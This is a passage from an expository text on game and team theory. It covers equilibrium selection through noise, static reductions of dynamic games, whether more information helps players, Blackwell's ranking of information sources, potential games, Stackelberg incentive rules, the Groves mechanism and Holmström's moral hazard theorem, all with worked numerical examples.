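If $\beta=1$, the slope drops out of the formula and $x_1$ is always $x_0/2$. The players' costs then differ only in that player 1 pays for $u_0$ and player 2 pays for $v_0$. Adding $v_0^2$ to player 1's cost doesn't change its best responses, because it doesn't control $v_0$. Adding $u_0^2$ to player 2's cost is just as harmless. Both players then minimise

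$$x_2^2+u_1^2+u_0^2+v_0^2,$$

so the game is equivalent to a team (it is a potential game, a class that a later section discusses). In the team optimum, each of the three actions moves the state a quarter of the way to zero.

Even then, a discontinuous rule for $u_1$ can sustain a worse result, which is a person-by-person optimum of the equivalent team but not globally optimal. Suppose player 1 threatens a very large $u_1$ unless $x_1$ is exactly $2x_0/3$. Player 2 will then choose $v_0=0$, and player 1 does best to move the state by a third of $x_0$ in each stage. The common cost is $x_0^2/3$ instead of $x_0^2/4$.

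### How a little noise selects one equilibrium

Başar proposed a way to remove the extra equilibria in 1976. Add a small random disturbance to the state:

$$x_1 = x_0+u_0+v_0+w,$$

where $w$ has mean zero and can take values anywhere on the line. Player 1 can no longer work out $x_1$ in advance, and no value of $x_1$ proves that anyone has deviated. Its rule now has to be optimal for practically every $x_1$, since any of them might occur. The rule must therefore be $u_1=-x_1/2$, which fixes the slope at $-1/2$.

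With this rule, the average value of $x_1$ is $4x_0/(7+\beta)$. The noise adds to the costs, but its variance doesn't affect the best strategies because the costs are quadratic. The strategies therefore stay the same as the noise shrinks to zero, which leaves only one equilibrium from the continuum.

The economist Reinhard Selten had a similar idea, and he and Başar submitted their papers a month apart in 1974. In Selten's approach, players occasionally make mistakes, so every part of the game has some chance of occurring. *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium for a Certain Class of Mean Field Games* (2025) studies how to select an equilibrium in games with so many players that no individual player matters, and constructs explicit cases with several equilibria.

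In Başar's example, forgetting $x_0$ would have the same effect as noise. If player 1 remembers only $x_1$ when it chooses $u_1$, it needs a single rule that works for every starting state. The rule must give $-x_1/2$ at every $x_1$ that could arise, so the slope is again $-1/2$.

But memory can still matter in games with noise. If the next state depends on the last two states and the noise enters in the usual place, Başar finds that the selected strategies use the whole history of states. Some threats also survive small noise. In the two-round game, the threat survives a public report with an error rate of up to 1/16, because carrying it out is an equilibrium. By contrast, the noise in Başar's example removes threats that player 1 would not want to carry out.

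### Turning a dynamic problem into a static one

If players can work out some of what they see, one can remove the effect of earlier actions from their observations and solve a static problem instead. Sanjari, Başar and Yüksel (2021), in *Isomorphism Properties of Optimality and Equilibrium Solutions Under Equivalent Information Structure Transformations*, show that this preserves a team's optimum but not always an equilibrium.

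One method, described earlier for teams, treats each observation as independent noise and multiplies the costs by a ratio of probabilities to compensate. The ratio doesn't depend on anyone's strategy. Every set of strategies has the same expected costs in the new game as in the original, so the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

Another method subtracts the predicted effect of earlier actions. Suppose agent 1 chooses $u_1$ and agent 2 then sees $y=\omega+u_1$, where $\omega$ is random. If agent 2 also knows everything that agent 1 knew, it can use agent 1's strategy to calculate $u_1$ and recover $\omega$. The static version lets agent 2 see $\omega$ directly. Agent 2 can calculate the same things in both versions as long as agent 1 follows that strategy.

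The dynamic and static versions differ when agent 1 deviates. In the dynamic version, $y$ changes and agent 2 reacts to the new value without knowing that agent 1's strategy has changed. In the static version, $\omega$ stays the same and so does agent 2's action.

Sanjari and colleagues give an example in which the dynamic game has an equilibrium but its static version has none. Agent 1 wants the total $u_1+u_2+\omega$ to equal a positive number $B$, agent 2 wants it to equal zero, and each minimizes its squared error. In the dynamic version, agent 2 sees $y=u_1+\omega$ and can choose $u_2=-y$. The total is then zero whatever agent 1 does, so $u_1=0$ and $u_2=-y$ form an equilibrium. In the static version, agent 2 sees only $\omega$ and has to guess $u_1$. Agent 1 always does best by choosing $B$ more than agent 2's guess, so the guess can't be correct and there is no equilibrium.

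Başar's two-stage game can lose equilibria in the same way. If player 1 sees only $x_0$ when it chooses $u_1$, it can't react to $x_1$, so the slope $s$ must be zero. The equilibrium with $x_1=x_0/2$ survives. But when $\beta$ is not 1, the equilibrium with $s=-1/2$ disappears, even though it is the only one free of empty threats.

The subtraction method always preserves a team optimum, because it keeps the cost of each complete set of strategies. It doesn't always preserve person-by-person optima. Suppose both agents pay

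$$\tfrac{1}{2}u_1^2+2(u_2-\omega)^2-(u_1-u_2+\omega)^2.$$

In the dynamic version, $u_1=0$ and $u_2=y$ form a person-by-person optimum, because if agent 1 changes its action, agent 2's action changes too and the cost becomes $\tfrac{5}{2}u_1^2$. The matching static strategies are $u_1=0$ and $u_2=\omega$. Agent 2's action no longer changes with agent 1's, so the cost is $-\tfrac{1}{2}u_1^2$, and agent 1 can lower it by choosing any nonzero action.

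The problem disappears if agent 2 also sees $u_1$, because it can then subtract the actual action instead of the predicted one. This method doesn't depend on strategies either, so it preserves equilibria:

| How to make the observations static | Team optima | Person-by-person optima | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat them as noise and reweight the costs | Same | Same | Same |
| Subtract the predicted effect of earlier actions | Same | May change | May change |
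| Let agents see earlier actions and subtract their actual effect | Same | Same | Same |

The last row compares two versions in which agents see the earlier actions. Letting agents see those actions when they otherwise couldn't can add equilibria.

Sanjari and colleagues also find conditions that make it safe to subtract predicted effects when each agent acts once. The costs must be smooth and jointly convex in all the actions, and each agent's action must respond linearly to earlier actions. If one agent's action affects what another sees, the two agents' costs must also be proportional. The example with $B$ fails this last condition. In zero-sum games where the strategies also respond linearly, it is enough for the cost to be smooth, convex in the minimiser's actions and concave in the maximiser's.

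Suppose a zero-sum game has no randomness and has a unique equilibrium in strategies that use only the current state. If it also has an equilibrium in strategies that use only the initial state, both equilibria lead to the same actions. In games with separate payoffs, the two kinds of strategy generally lead to different results, as in Başar's example. The difference often shrinks as the number of players grows, because each player then has less influence on what the others see.

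## Does more information always help?

Free extra information never lowers a team's optimum. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of strategies open to the team, and suppose one member gets an extra observation. The new set $\mathcal{G}'$ still contains every old strategy, because the member can follow its old rule and ignore the observation. Therefore

$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}'} J(g) \;\ge\; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} J(g).$$

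The gain from more information can be zero. In the earlier example of two forecasters whose reports should add up to $x$, the average squared error is 1/3, and it stays at 1/3 if each also sees the other's observation. A third observation of the same quality, shown to either forecaster, lowers it to 1/4.

The inequality compares team optima, so it doesn't guarantee that more information helps a team that reaches only a person-by-person optimum. Two Hi-Lo players who both see a coin toss could settle on High after heads and Low after tails. Neither gains by changing alone, but they get 1.5 on average instead of the 2 they would get by always choosing High.

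### Why the proof fails in a game

In a game, the same reasoning works only while the other agents' strategies stay fixed. For any given $g^{-i}$, extra information can't lower the best payoff that agent $i$ can reach. Agent $i$ could still ignore the information, but if the others know that it is better informed, they will expect it to use the information and will change their own strategies.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, illustrate this with a card game by Bassan and colleagues. A card is red or black with equal probability. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets 2 dollars, right or wrong. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets 6 dollars and the other gets nothing.

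If neither player has seen the card, player 2 names the colour that player 1 didn't, and each expects a payoff of 3. If both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets 2.

Seeing the card makes player 1 worse off even if player 2 doesn't see it, as long as player 2 knows that player 1 has. Naming the true colour gives player 1 either 2 or 6, while naming the wrong one gives at most 2. Player 2 therefore trusts player 1's guess and copies it, and each gets 2.

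| Who sees the card | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Both players | 2 | 2 |
| Player 1, and player 2 knows it | 2 | 2 |
| Player 1, in secret | 6 | 0 |
| Player 1, who has published its rule | 4 | 2 |

If player 1 looks in secret, player 2 still names the other colour, and player 1 always wins the 6. Information acquired in secret can't hurt an agent, because the others keep their old strategies and the argument with $g^{-i}$ fixed applies.

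In the last row, before seeing the card, player 1 publishes a rule that it will name the true colour two times in three. Player 2 then expects 2 whether it names the same colour as player 1 or the other one. If player 2 names the other one, player 1 expects $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 6=4$. (Player 1 can break the tie by telling the truth slightly less often.) So the same information costs player 1 a dollar if its strategy is private and earns it a dollar if its strategy is known. More generally, an agent that publishes its rule first can't lose from extra information that it alone receives, because it can publish its old rule and the others will respond as they did before.

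A team that wants the largest total would just name different colours and collect 6, whatever its members know.

### News that arrives before a deal

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) explained how news can destroy insurance. For example, two agents each value wealth $w$ at $\sqrt{w}$, and one of them, chosen with equal probability, will receive 1 while the other receives 0. If neither knows who it will be, they agree to share equally, and each gets utility $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$. If someone announces the outcome before they can agree, the lucky one has no reason to share, so each agent's expected utility before the announcement is only $\tfrac12\sqrt{1}+\tfrac12\sqrt{0}=0.5$.

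Each would give up as much as 0.25, half of its share, to prevent the announcement, since $\sqrt{0.5-0.25}=0.5$. Hirshleifer likewise concludes that a community of risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. A team that maximises the sum $\sqrt{w_1}+\sqrt{w_2}$ shares whether or not the announcement is made and gets 1.41, compared with 1 if nobody shares.

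Less reliable news does less harm. Suppose a public forecast names the lucky agent and is right 80% of the time. The agents can still insure each other at fair odds, which leaves the agent it names with 0.8 for certain and the other with 0.2. Before the forecast, each agent's expected utility is $(\sqrt{0.8}+\sqrt{0.2})/2\approx 0.67$.

The timing matters because the agents can't commit before they meet. If they have already signed a binding agreement, the announcement changes nothing. Hirshleifer thought this case was more realistic, since people trade all the time and have usually adjusted to public information before more news arrives. Early news can also be useful if people have to decide what to produce, and that gain may outweigh the lost insurance.

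Hirshleifer's own example, a market for corn, shows how much secret news can be worth to one trader. Everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if the year is good (probability 0.6) or 80 if it is bad. A claim to one unit next year costs 0.3 units of present corn if it pays only in a good year and 0.5 if it pays only in a bad one. A trader who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell their 80 bad-year claims, which they know are worthless, for 40 units of present corn and use those to buy 133 more units for the good year. Before the trader knows what the news will be, the chance to trade on it is worth about as much as doubling their corn next year.

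If everyone hears the same news, no one benefits, because prices adjust at once and the traders, being alike, each end up with the corn they already had. The trader who hears the news secretly gains only what the others lose, so people may spend real resources finding out things that don't help them as a group.

### Who gains from a better forecast?

Başar and Ho (1974), in *Informational Properties of the Nash Solutions of Two Stochastic Nonzero-Sum Games*, compared two games in which both players act once, at the same time, after observing an unknown quantity $x$ with Gaussian noise. In the first game, both want to cancel $x$, but each pays for its own effort. In its simplest form, they minimise

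$$\text{player 1: } (x+u+v)^2+u^2, \qquad \text{player 2: } (x+u+v)^2+v^2.$$

In the second game, a duopoly, two firms choose outputs $q$ and $r$ and sell at the price $m+x-q-r$, where $m$ is the average level of demand and $x$ is the part they have to forecast. There are no production costs, so each firm earns the price times its output.

Let $x$ and both observation errors have mean 0 and variance 1. In the duopoly, each firm adds 1/5 of its observation to its usual output. In the first game, each player subtracts 1/5 of its observation. Suppose player 1 sees $x$ exactly, and player 2 knows this. In both games, the fraction player 1 uses then rises to 3/7, and the fraction player 2 uses falls to 1/7.

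| | First game: cost to player 1 | First game: cost to player 2 | Duopoly: firm 1's profit from forecasting | Duopoly: firm 2's profit from forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both see $x$ with noise | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Player 1 sees $x$ exactly | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.184 | 0.041 |

The last two columns leave out the $m^2/9$ that each firm earns from average demand, which doesn't depend on the forecasts.

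In the first game both players gain, but player 2 gains about twice as much as player 1 because the better-informed player takes on more of the work. Başar and Ho had found the same pattern in symmetric versions of this game and named it the "odd couple" effect, after Neil Simon's comedy. In the duopoly, firm 2 loses because firm 1 now expands its output more when demand is high, leaving less of the extra demand for firm 2.

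The strategies change in the same way because both games are equivalent to the same team problem, apart from signs and the constant $m$. The team minimises $(x-q-r)^2+q^2+r^2$, and its cost has to fall when a member learns more, here from 0.60 to 0.43. But the equivalence holds only for the strategies. Each player's payoff also includes terms that the player can't influence and that the team's cost leaves out, and in the duopoly those terms change to firm 2's disadvantage.

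Başar and Ho prove that better information has these effects for all positive weights on effort, all levels of noise, and production costs that grow with the square of output. They warn that both models are too special to support general conclusions. They also cite an example by Ho and Blau in which "mutual ignorance might lead to mutual bliss".

Firms can also lose by pooling what they know. If the two firms in the example share their noisy observations, each one's profit from forecasting falls from 0.080 to 0.074, because their outputs now rise and fall together. Clarke (1983), in *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing*, concludes that the firms in an industry never all want to share such information unless they may also coordinate their output afterwards. Clarke also concludes that society would do best if they shared and still competed. The conclusion about firms' incentives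 doesn't hold for every kind of production cost. If each firm also has a production cost of half the square of its output, pooling raises its profit from forecasting slightly, from 0.0612 to 0.0625.

### Ranking sources of information

For a single decision-maker, one can ask when one source of information is better than another whatever the decision is. The statistician David Blackwell answered this in the early 1950s. Suppose source A gives signal $a$ with probability $Q_A(a \mid x)$ when the state is $x$, and source B gives signal $b$ with probability $Q_B(b \mid x)$. B is a garbling of A if someone who sees only A's signal could produce B's by adding noise:

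$$Q_B(b \mid x) = \sum_a \kappa(b \mid a)\, Q_A(a \mid x),$$

where the noise $\kappa$ doesn't depend on the state. For example, a medical test that is right 90% of the time becomes one that is right 70% of the time if someone reverses a quarter of the results at random. Blackwell's theorem states that A is at least as good as B in every decision problem if and only if B is a garbling of A.

If B can be made from A by adding noise, anyone who has A can make B and then do whatever they would have done with B, so A is at least as useful in every decision problem. The converse holds because the sources that one can make from A by adding noise form a convex set. If B lies outside that set, a plane separates B from it, and the plane's coefficients define a decision problem in which B does better than A.

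Many sources can't be ranked in this way. Suppose one test is positive for every ill patient and half of the healthy ones, while another is positive for half of the ill patients and none of the healthy ones. A negative result on the first test proves that a patient is healthy, and a positive result on the second proves that a patient is ill. Which test is better depends on whether it is worse to miss an ill patient or to misdiagnose a healthy one.

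**Teams.** Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya extended Blackwell's result to two-member teams with finitely many signals. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2022) extends it to any number of members and to continuous signals, provided that the observations can be treated as independent noise after reweighting the costs. One information structure is better than another for every team if and only if each member can produce its own signal in the worse structure by garbling its own signal in the better one. For example, a structure in which only the first member sees $x$ is not comparable with one in which only the second does, because neither member can reproduce what the other sees.

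The members may use a shared random device for the garbling, as long as it is independent of the state and of their signals. Otherwise, the theorem would be false. Two members who see the same coin toss can't do better than two who see nothing, since the result on the better side of the coin is at least as good as the average over both sides. But members who see nothing can't produce matching coin tosses without a shared device.

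**Zero-sum games.** A player's own extra information can't hurt it here, even if the opponent knows about it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel caution that it isn't enough to say that the player can ignore the information, because the opponent's equilibrium strategy may change. The proof needs one more fact. If the game has an equilibrium, player 1's payoff in it is the most that player 1 can guarantee itself,

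$$\max_{g^1}\,\min_{g^2}\, J^1(g^1,g^2).$$

Extra information gives player 1 more strategies without giving the opponent any new ones. Each old strategy still guarantees what it did before, so player 1's best guaranteed payoff can't fall.

Marcin Pęski worked out the full ranking of information structures for finite zero-sum games in 2008. If the players' signals are independent given the state, structure A is better for a player than structure B in every such game exactly when the player's signal in B is a garbling of their signal in A, and the opponent's signal in A is a garbling of the opponent's signal in B. The ranking does not order two structures if both players learn more in one than in the other. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove a similar result for two opposing teams, each with a random device that its members share.

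**General games.** No comparable ranking exists when the players' interests are neither identical nor opposed. In another of Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel's examples, $x$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and two players each name a number at the same time. Each wants its number to be close to $x$, but its loss increases by 2 if the other player names $x$ exactly. If neither player knows $x$, both name 1/2 and each has an expected loss of 1/6. If both know $x$, both name it and each has a loss of 2.

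In general games, even a tiny change in the joint probabilities of the state and the signals can make equilibrium payoffs jump. In teams and zero-sum games, a small enough change has only a small effect on the optimal or equilibrium payoff.

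## Can self-interested agents be brought to the team's optimum?

Self-interested agents can sometimes be brought to the team's optimum, but usually only if someone commits to a rule or makes payments. Some methods said to reach "the team's optimum" produce the best result for only one of the agents.

### Games that are equivalent to a team

Two firms sell the same product at the price $12-q_1-q_2$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are their outputs, and they have no costs. Firm 1 earns $q_1(12-q_1-q_2)$, so its best response to $q_2$ is $(12-q_2)/2$. Firm 2's is the same with the roles reversed. In equilibrium each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If they maximised their total profit instead, each could produce 3 and earn 18.

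The equilibrium is nevertheless a team optimum for a different objective:

$$\Phi(q_1,q_2) = 12(q_1+q_2)-q_1^2-q_2^2-q_1q_2.$$

Firm 1's profit is $\Phi$ minus $(12q_2-q_2^2)$, a term that firm 1 can't influence. So if firm 1 alone changes its output, its profit changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does, and the same is true of firm 2. Monderer and Shapley, who named such games potential games in 1996, call $\Phi$ a potential. Başar traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Rosenthal.

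A team maximising $\Phi$ would produce 4 and 4, which gives 48, while 3 and 3 gives only 45. But nobody has a reason to care about $\Phi$ for its own sake. Each extra unit from firm 1 lowers the price by 1 and so reduces firm 2's profit by $q_2$. This loss is part of the resulting change in total profit but not of the change in $\Phi$. For the same reason, the firms could not rely on a promise to produce 3 each. Either could raise its profit from 18 to 20.25 by producing 4.5, which would cut the other's to 13.5.

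The transformation that Başar and Ho used to turn their two games into a team is more flexible, because it can multiply each player's cost by a positive constant as well as add terms that the player can't influence. It still can't turn a zero-sum game into a team if each player's best action depends on the other's. If a higher action by player 2 makes player 1 want to raise its own, then a higher action by player 1 makes player 2 want to lower its own, and multiplying the costs by positive constants can't remove this difference in sign.

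In the duopoly, $\Phi$ is strictly concave, so it has only one person-by-person optimum and the game has only one equilibrium. Other potentials have several person-by-person optima, as in Hi-Lo, where the potential is the shared payoff.

Traffic gives another example of a potential that differs from what the group would want. Ten drivers choose between a wide road, which always takes 10 minutes, and a narrow one, which takes as many minutes as it has cars. The potential adds up, for each road, the time the first driver would need alone, the time with two cars, and so on. With $n$ cars on the narrow road it is

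$$(1+2+\dots+n) + 10(10-n),$$

which is lowest at 55, when $n$ is 9 or 10. These are the equilibria, and the drivers spend 91 or 100 minutes in total. With five cars on each road they would spend only 75.

### Why time makes this harder

A player can ignore the extra terms only if it can't influence them, so Başar and Ho assume that nobody's information depends on anyone's actions. If firm 2 sees $q_1$ before it chooses, it will produce $6-q_1/2$. Firm 1 then earns $q_1(6-q_1/2)$, which is highest when it produces 6. Firm 2 responds by producing 3, and they earn 18 and 9. A team with objective $\Phi$ would still choose 4 and 4. The game is no longer equivalent to the team problem because firm 2's reaction makes the term $12q_2-q_2^2$ depend on firm 1's output.

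A Markov potential game is a dynamic version with a state that everyone's actions may affect. Write $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ for player $i$'s expected long-run payoff from state $s$ under strategies $\pi$. The definition in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that, for every state and every change by one player from $\pi_i$ to $\tilde\pi_i$,

$$V_i^{\tilde\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}(s)-V_i^{\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}(s) = \Phi^{\tilde\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}(s)-\Phi^{\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}(s).$$

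Strategies that maximise the potential are then a Nash equilibrium, and every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

A dynamic game may not be a potential game even if the players face a potential game in every state. Suppose two players each pick heads or tails in the first round. If their picks match, they move to a state in which player 1 gets 1. Otherwise they move to one in which player 2 gets 1. Nothing they do in the second round matters. Each round on its own is a potential game, because no action affects that round's payoffs. But the whole game is matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other doesn't, so it has no equilibrium without randomisation.

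The problem comes from how the first round affects the second. One remedy is to have the state change independently of the actions. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) calls the potential assumption "rigid" when the players don't share a payoff, because it restricts how the state can change.

Another remedy, used in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026), is to let each player's actions affect only its own part of the state. The paper also assumes that each step has a potential whose change matches the change in a player's reward whenever only that player's state or action changes. The difference between the player's reward and the potential can then depend only on the other players' states and actions. Under these assumptions, the whole game is a Markov potential game, and the condition on each step's rewards is usually easier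 to check than the one on long-run payoffs.

A third approach is to accept a small error. In a Markov $\alpha$-potential game, when one player changes strategy, the change in that player's payoff may differ from the change in $\Phi$ by up to $\alpha$. If strategies maximise $\Phi$, a deviation can't raise $\Phi$, so no player can gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) studies how players can learn in such games without a central controller, with applications to congestion.

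Potentials are useful for learning because when a player improves its own payoff, it also raises $\Phi$. Separate learners are therefore in effect maximizing the same function, though they may still stop at a poor person-by-person optimum.

### A rule that the follower can see

An agent that can commit to a strategy may be able to change the others' incentives. Suppose a leader chooses $u$, a follower chooses $v$, and each wants to keep its own cost low:

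$$\text{leader: } u^2+(v-1)^2, \qquad \text{follower: } v^2+(u-v)^2.$$

The leader wants $u=0$ and $v=1$. The follower wants $v$ to be small and close to $u$. If they choose at the same time, the leader picks $u=0$ whatever it expects the follower to do, so the follower picks $v=0$. The leader's cost is then 1 and the follower's is 0.

Now the leader commits to the rule $u=2(v-1)$. The follower's cost becomes

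$$v^2+(2v-2-v)^2 = v^2+(v-2)^2,$$

which is lowest at $v=1$. The rule then gives $u=0$, so the leader gets exactly what it wants and pays nothing. The follower's cost rises to 2, but if it stayed at $v=0$ the leader would have to choose $u=-2$ and the follower would pay 4.

The leader needs to commit because it would not want to carry out this threat. If the follower chooses $v=0$, the leader's cost is 5 with $u=-2$ but only 1 with $u=0$. A follower that expected the leader to reconsider would therefore stay at $v=0$. The leader also has to see $v$. Otherwise it can commit only to a fixed $u$, and the best choice is $u=0.4$. The follower responds with $v=0.2$, and the leader's cost falls only to 0.8.

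| What the leader does | $u$ | $v$ | Leader's cost | Follower's cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no commitment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Commits to $u=0.4$ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Commits to $u=2(v-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Commits to $u=3v-1$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Control theorists call the third result "team-optimal", even though the sum of the costs has doubled. They use the name because they calculate the target as if the follower shared the leader's objective. *Model-free Resilient Controller Design based on Incentive Feedback Stackelberg Game and Q-learning* (2024), for example, defines the team-optimal solution as the pair of strategies that jointly minimises the leader's cost. The last row shows that the same kind of rule can reach the optimum for the sum instead, if the leader is willing to aim for it. The model also gives the follower no way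 to refuse, though a follower that could walk away at a cost below 2 would do so.

### Why a straight line is enough

Zheng and Başar (1982), in *Existence and derivation of optimal affine incentive schemes for Stackelberg games*, show that rules like these exist in a large class of problems. Let $(u^t,v^t)$ be the pair the leader wants and let $F(u,v)$ be the follower's cost. For single numbers, the rule is

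$$u = u^t+M(v-v^t), \qquad M = -\frac{\partial F/\partial v}{\partial F/\partial u},$$

with both derivatives taken at the target. In the example they are 4 and $-2$, so $M=2$.

The proof is geometric. Consider all the pairs $(u,v)$ at which the follower's cost $F$ is no higher than at the target. If $F$ is strictly convex, these pairs form a rounded region, in this case an ellipse, with the target on its edge. The rule is the tangent line at the target. The line touches the region only there, so the follower's cost is higher at every other point on the line. With more dimensions, a plane that touches the region at the target replaces the line.

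The theorem requires the follower's cost to be strictly convex and differentiable, the leader to see the follower's action perfectly, and the rule to be enforceable. At the target, the follower's cost must also change with small changes in $u$, since otherwise small adjustments give the leader no leverage. Any target that meets these conditions will do, whatever the leader's own cost. If the leader wanted $u=v=0.5$, for instance, the condition on small changes would fail, because the follower's cost is flat in $u$ wherever $u=v$. A harsher rule, such as $u=10$ unless $v$ is exactly 0.5, would still work. Zheng and Başar prefer linear rules partly because they lack such an explicit threat. Under the linear rule in the original example, if the follower misses $v=1$ by 0.1, the leader moves $u$ by only 0.2.

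A leader who sees only part of what the follower does can control only that part. A manager who sees a worker's total hours can induce any total, but the worker will divide those hours between tasks as the worker prefers. Zheng and Başar solve this case by first working out how the follower will choose the unseen part, then applying the same argument to what the leader sees.

Başar (1984), in *Affine Incentive Schemes for Stochastic Systems with Dynamic Information*, extends the result to uncertainty. Both agents see common information $z$, and the leader may also have private information $y$, which one can define so that it is independent of $z$. The leader again sees the follower's action. When the actions are single numbers, the rule has the form

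$$u = u^t(z,y)+M(z,y)\,\big(v-v^t(z)\big).$$

The leader's strategy is still a straight line in $v$, but the line can depend on $z$ and $y$ in complicated ways. The follower's cost must be strictly convex in both actions for every state. For every $z$, the follower's expected cost must be differentiable and must respond to the leader's strategy near the target, and its derivatives there must vary continuously with $z$. In a numerical example, Başar finds two rules that work, one whose slope depends on the leader's private information and one whose slope does not.

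In a simple case, the leader wants $v$ to match an unknown $x$ instead of 1, and neither agent knows more than $z$. The leader can then commit to $u=2(v-\mathbb{E}[x\mid z])$, and the follower will set $v$ to the leader's best estimate of $x$.

In a dynamic system the leader may not see the follower's actions, but it can sometimes tell from the states that the follower has deviated. Başar points out that in linear-quadratic games without noise, the current and previous states are enough for this. This redundant memory creates many Nash equilibria in such games, but it also lets the leader check whether the follower complied. Başar counts persuasion by a committed sender as another way to induce the behaviour a leader wants.

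These rules depend heavily on the leader knowing the follower's cost. If the follower cares only half as much about staying close to $u$, so that its cost is $v^2+\tfrac12(u-v)^2$, the rule $u=2(v-1)$ leads to $v=2/3$ and raises the leader's cost from 0 to 0.56. *Stochastic incentive problems* (Başar, 1989) extends the approach to two followers and several levels of hierarchy, and uses the remaining freedom in the leader's rule to make it less sensitive to such errors. *Robust Incentive Stackelberg Mean Field Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Game with Model Uncertainty* (2025) considers a large population of followers and a leader who is unsure of the model, and aims to reach the target approximately.

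### Paying people to tell the truth

The head of an organisation often can't calculate such a rule, because only the employees know their own circumstances. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) asks how pay can still induce them to behave as a team.

Two familiar schemes work under the right conditions. The head can pay a wage to employees who do the right thing and nothing to those who don't, but must then know what the right thing was. Or the head can give each employee a fixed salary plus a share of the organisation's profit. All the employees then want the highest total profit, and the head needs to see only that total. But one employee's bad decision lowers everyone's pay.

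Groves's own scheme is for a conglomerate whose divisions affect each other only through the head's decisions. Each manager keeps the division's profit. The head also pays each manager the profit that all the other divisions can expect, given the messages the head has received, minus a constant:

$$\text{pay of } i = \text{profit of } i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{profits of the others} \,\Big|\, \text{messages}\Big] - A_i.$$

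Each manager's expected pay differs from the whole organisation's expected profit only by a constant, so the team optimum is a Nash equilibrium. The head doesn't have to check whether anyone's message is accurate.

Suppose two divisions want the same machine, which is worth 7 to division A and 10 to division B. If the head gave it to whoever reported the higher value, both would exaggerate. Under Groves's scheme, truthful reports give the machine to B, and the head pays A 10, the machine's value to B. If A wins the machine by reporting 12, it gets a machine worth 7 and no payment. B would also lose by reporting 5, because A would get the machine and B would be paid only 7 instead of getting a machine worth 10.

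The amount subtracted can depend on the other division's report, because a division can't influence that. If the head subtracts what the other division could have had without it, B pays 7 for the machine and A pays nothing. This is a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the highest losing bid. *Incentive-based Decentralization* describes the general principle as charging or paying people for the effect of their choices on everyone else, which makes honesty the best strategy whatever the others do. The same principle would fix the traffic example. With $n$ cars on the narrow road, each delays the other $n-1$ by a minute. If each driver pays a toll worth $n-1$ minutes, the travel time and toll on the narrow road add up to 9 minutes with five cars and would add up to 11 with a sixth. Five drivers therefore take it, and the total travel time is 75 minutes.

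The theorem requires the managers' information to be independent, since otherwise one manager could learn about its own division from another's message. It also requires that each division's profit depend only on its own decisions and the head's, and that the organisation's payoff be the sum of these profits. The head can set the average of the payments by choosing the constants, but in any given case there may be a surplus or a deficit.

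### Holmström's theorem

Profit-sharing works in Groves's model, however small the shares, because the managers care only about their pay. It fails if they also dislike effort and have to divide the output among themselves.

Suppose two partners choose efforts $a_1$ and $a_2$, produce $a_1+a_2$, split the output equally, and each bear a cost of $a_i^2/2$. Total output minus total cost is highest when both efforts are 1, which leaves each partner with 0.5. But each partner gets only half of what an extra unit of their effort produces, so self-interested partners each choose an effort of 1/2 and are left with 0.375.

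Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that no other way of dividing the output solves the problem. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, states the assumptions in full:

- There are at least two members. Each cares only about money minus the cost of its own effort, so nobody is averse to risk.
- Output rises with everyone's effort and is concave, while each member's cost rises with effort and is convex. Both are differentiable.
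- Members can't see each other's efforts, so their shares $s_i(x)$ can depend only on total output $x$.
- The efficient efforts are all positive and produce a positive surplus.

Under these assumptions, no sharing rule that balances the budget, so that $\sum_i s_i(x)=x$ at every level of output $x$, makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium.

A short argument with derivatives suggests why. Each member would have to receive the whole value of its last bit of effort, so every share would have to rise by 1 when output rises by 1, but the shares can rise by only 1 in total. Border points out that this isn't a full proof, since it covers only smooth sharing rules, and a rule with jumps might do better.

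The full proof looks at a small shortfall. In the example, suppose output is $2-\varepsilon$. One partner must have cut its effort to $1-\varepsilon$, which saved it

$$\tfrac12-\tfrac12(1-\varepsilon)^2 = \varepsilon-\tfrac12\varepsilon^2.$$

To deter this, the partner's share has to fall by at least that much. But nobody knows which partner did it, so both shares have to fall, by at least $2\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2$ in total. Whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1, this is more than the fall in output, which is only $\varepsilon$.

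### Ways round the theorem

**Money can leave the team.** In Border's example of such a scheme, each member gets a bonus larger than its cost of effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. In the partnership, a bonus of 0.9 each would be enough. An outside owner would keep the remaining 0.2, or everything if the partners fall short. Holmström saw this as a new role for an owner who does no work, and argued that it gives firms with such owners an advantage over partnerships.

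The scheme has two weaknesses. First, both partners doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because a partner who produced the output of 2 alone would bear a cost of 2 and earn only 0.9. Second, the owner profits if the partners fall short of that output. The owner could secretly pay one partner 1 to hold back slightly, keep almost all the output and still come out ahead.

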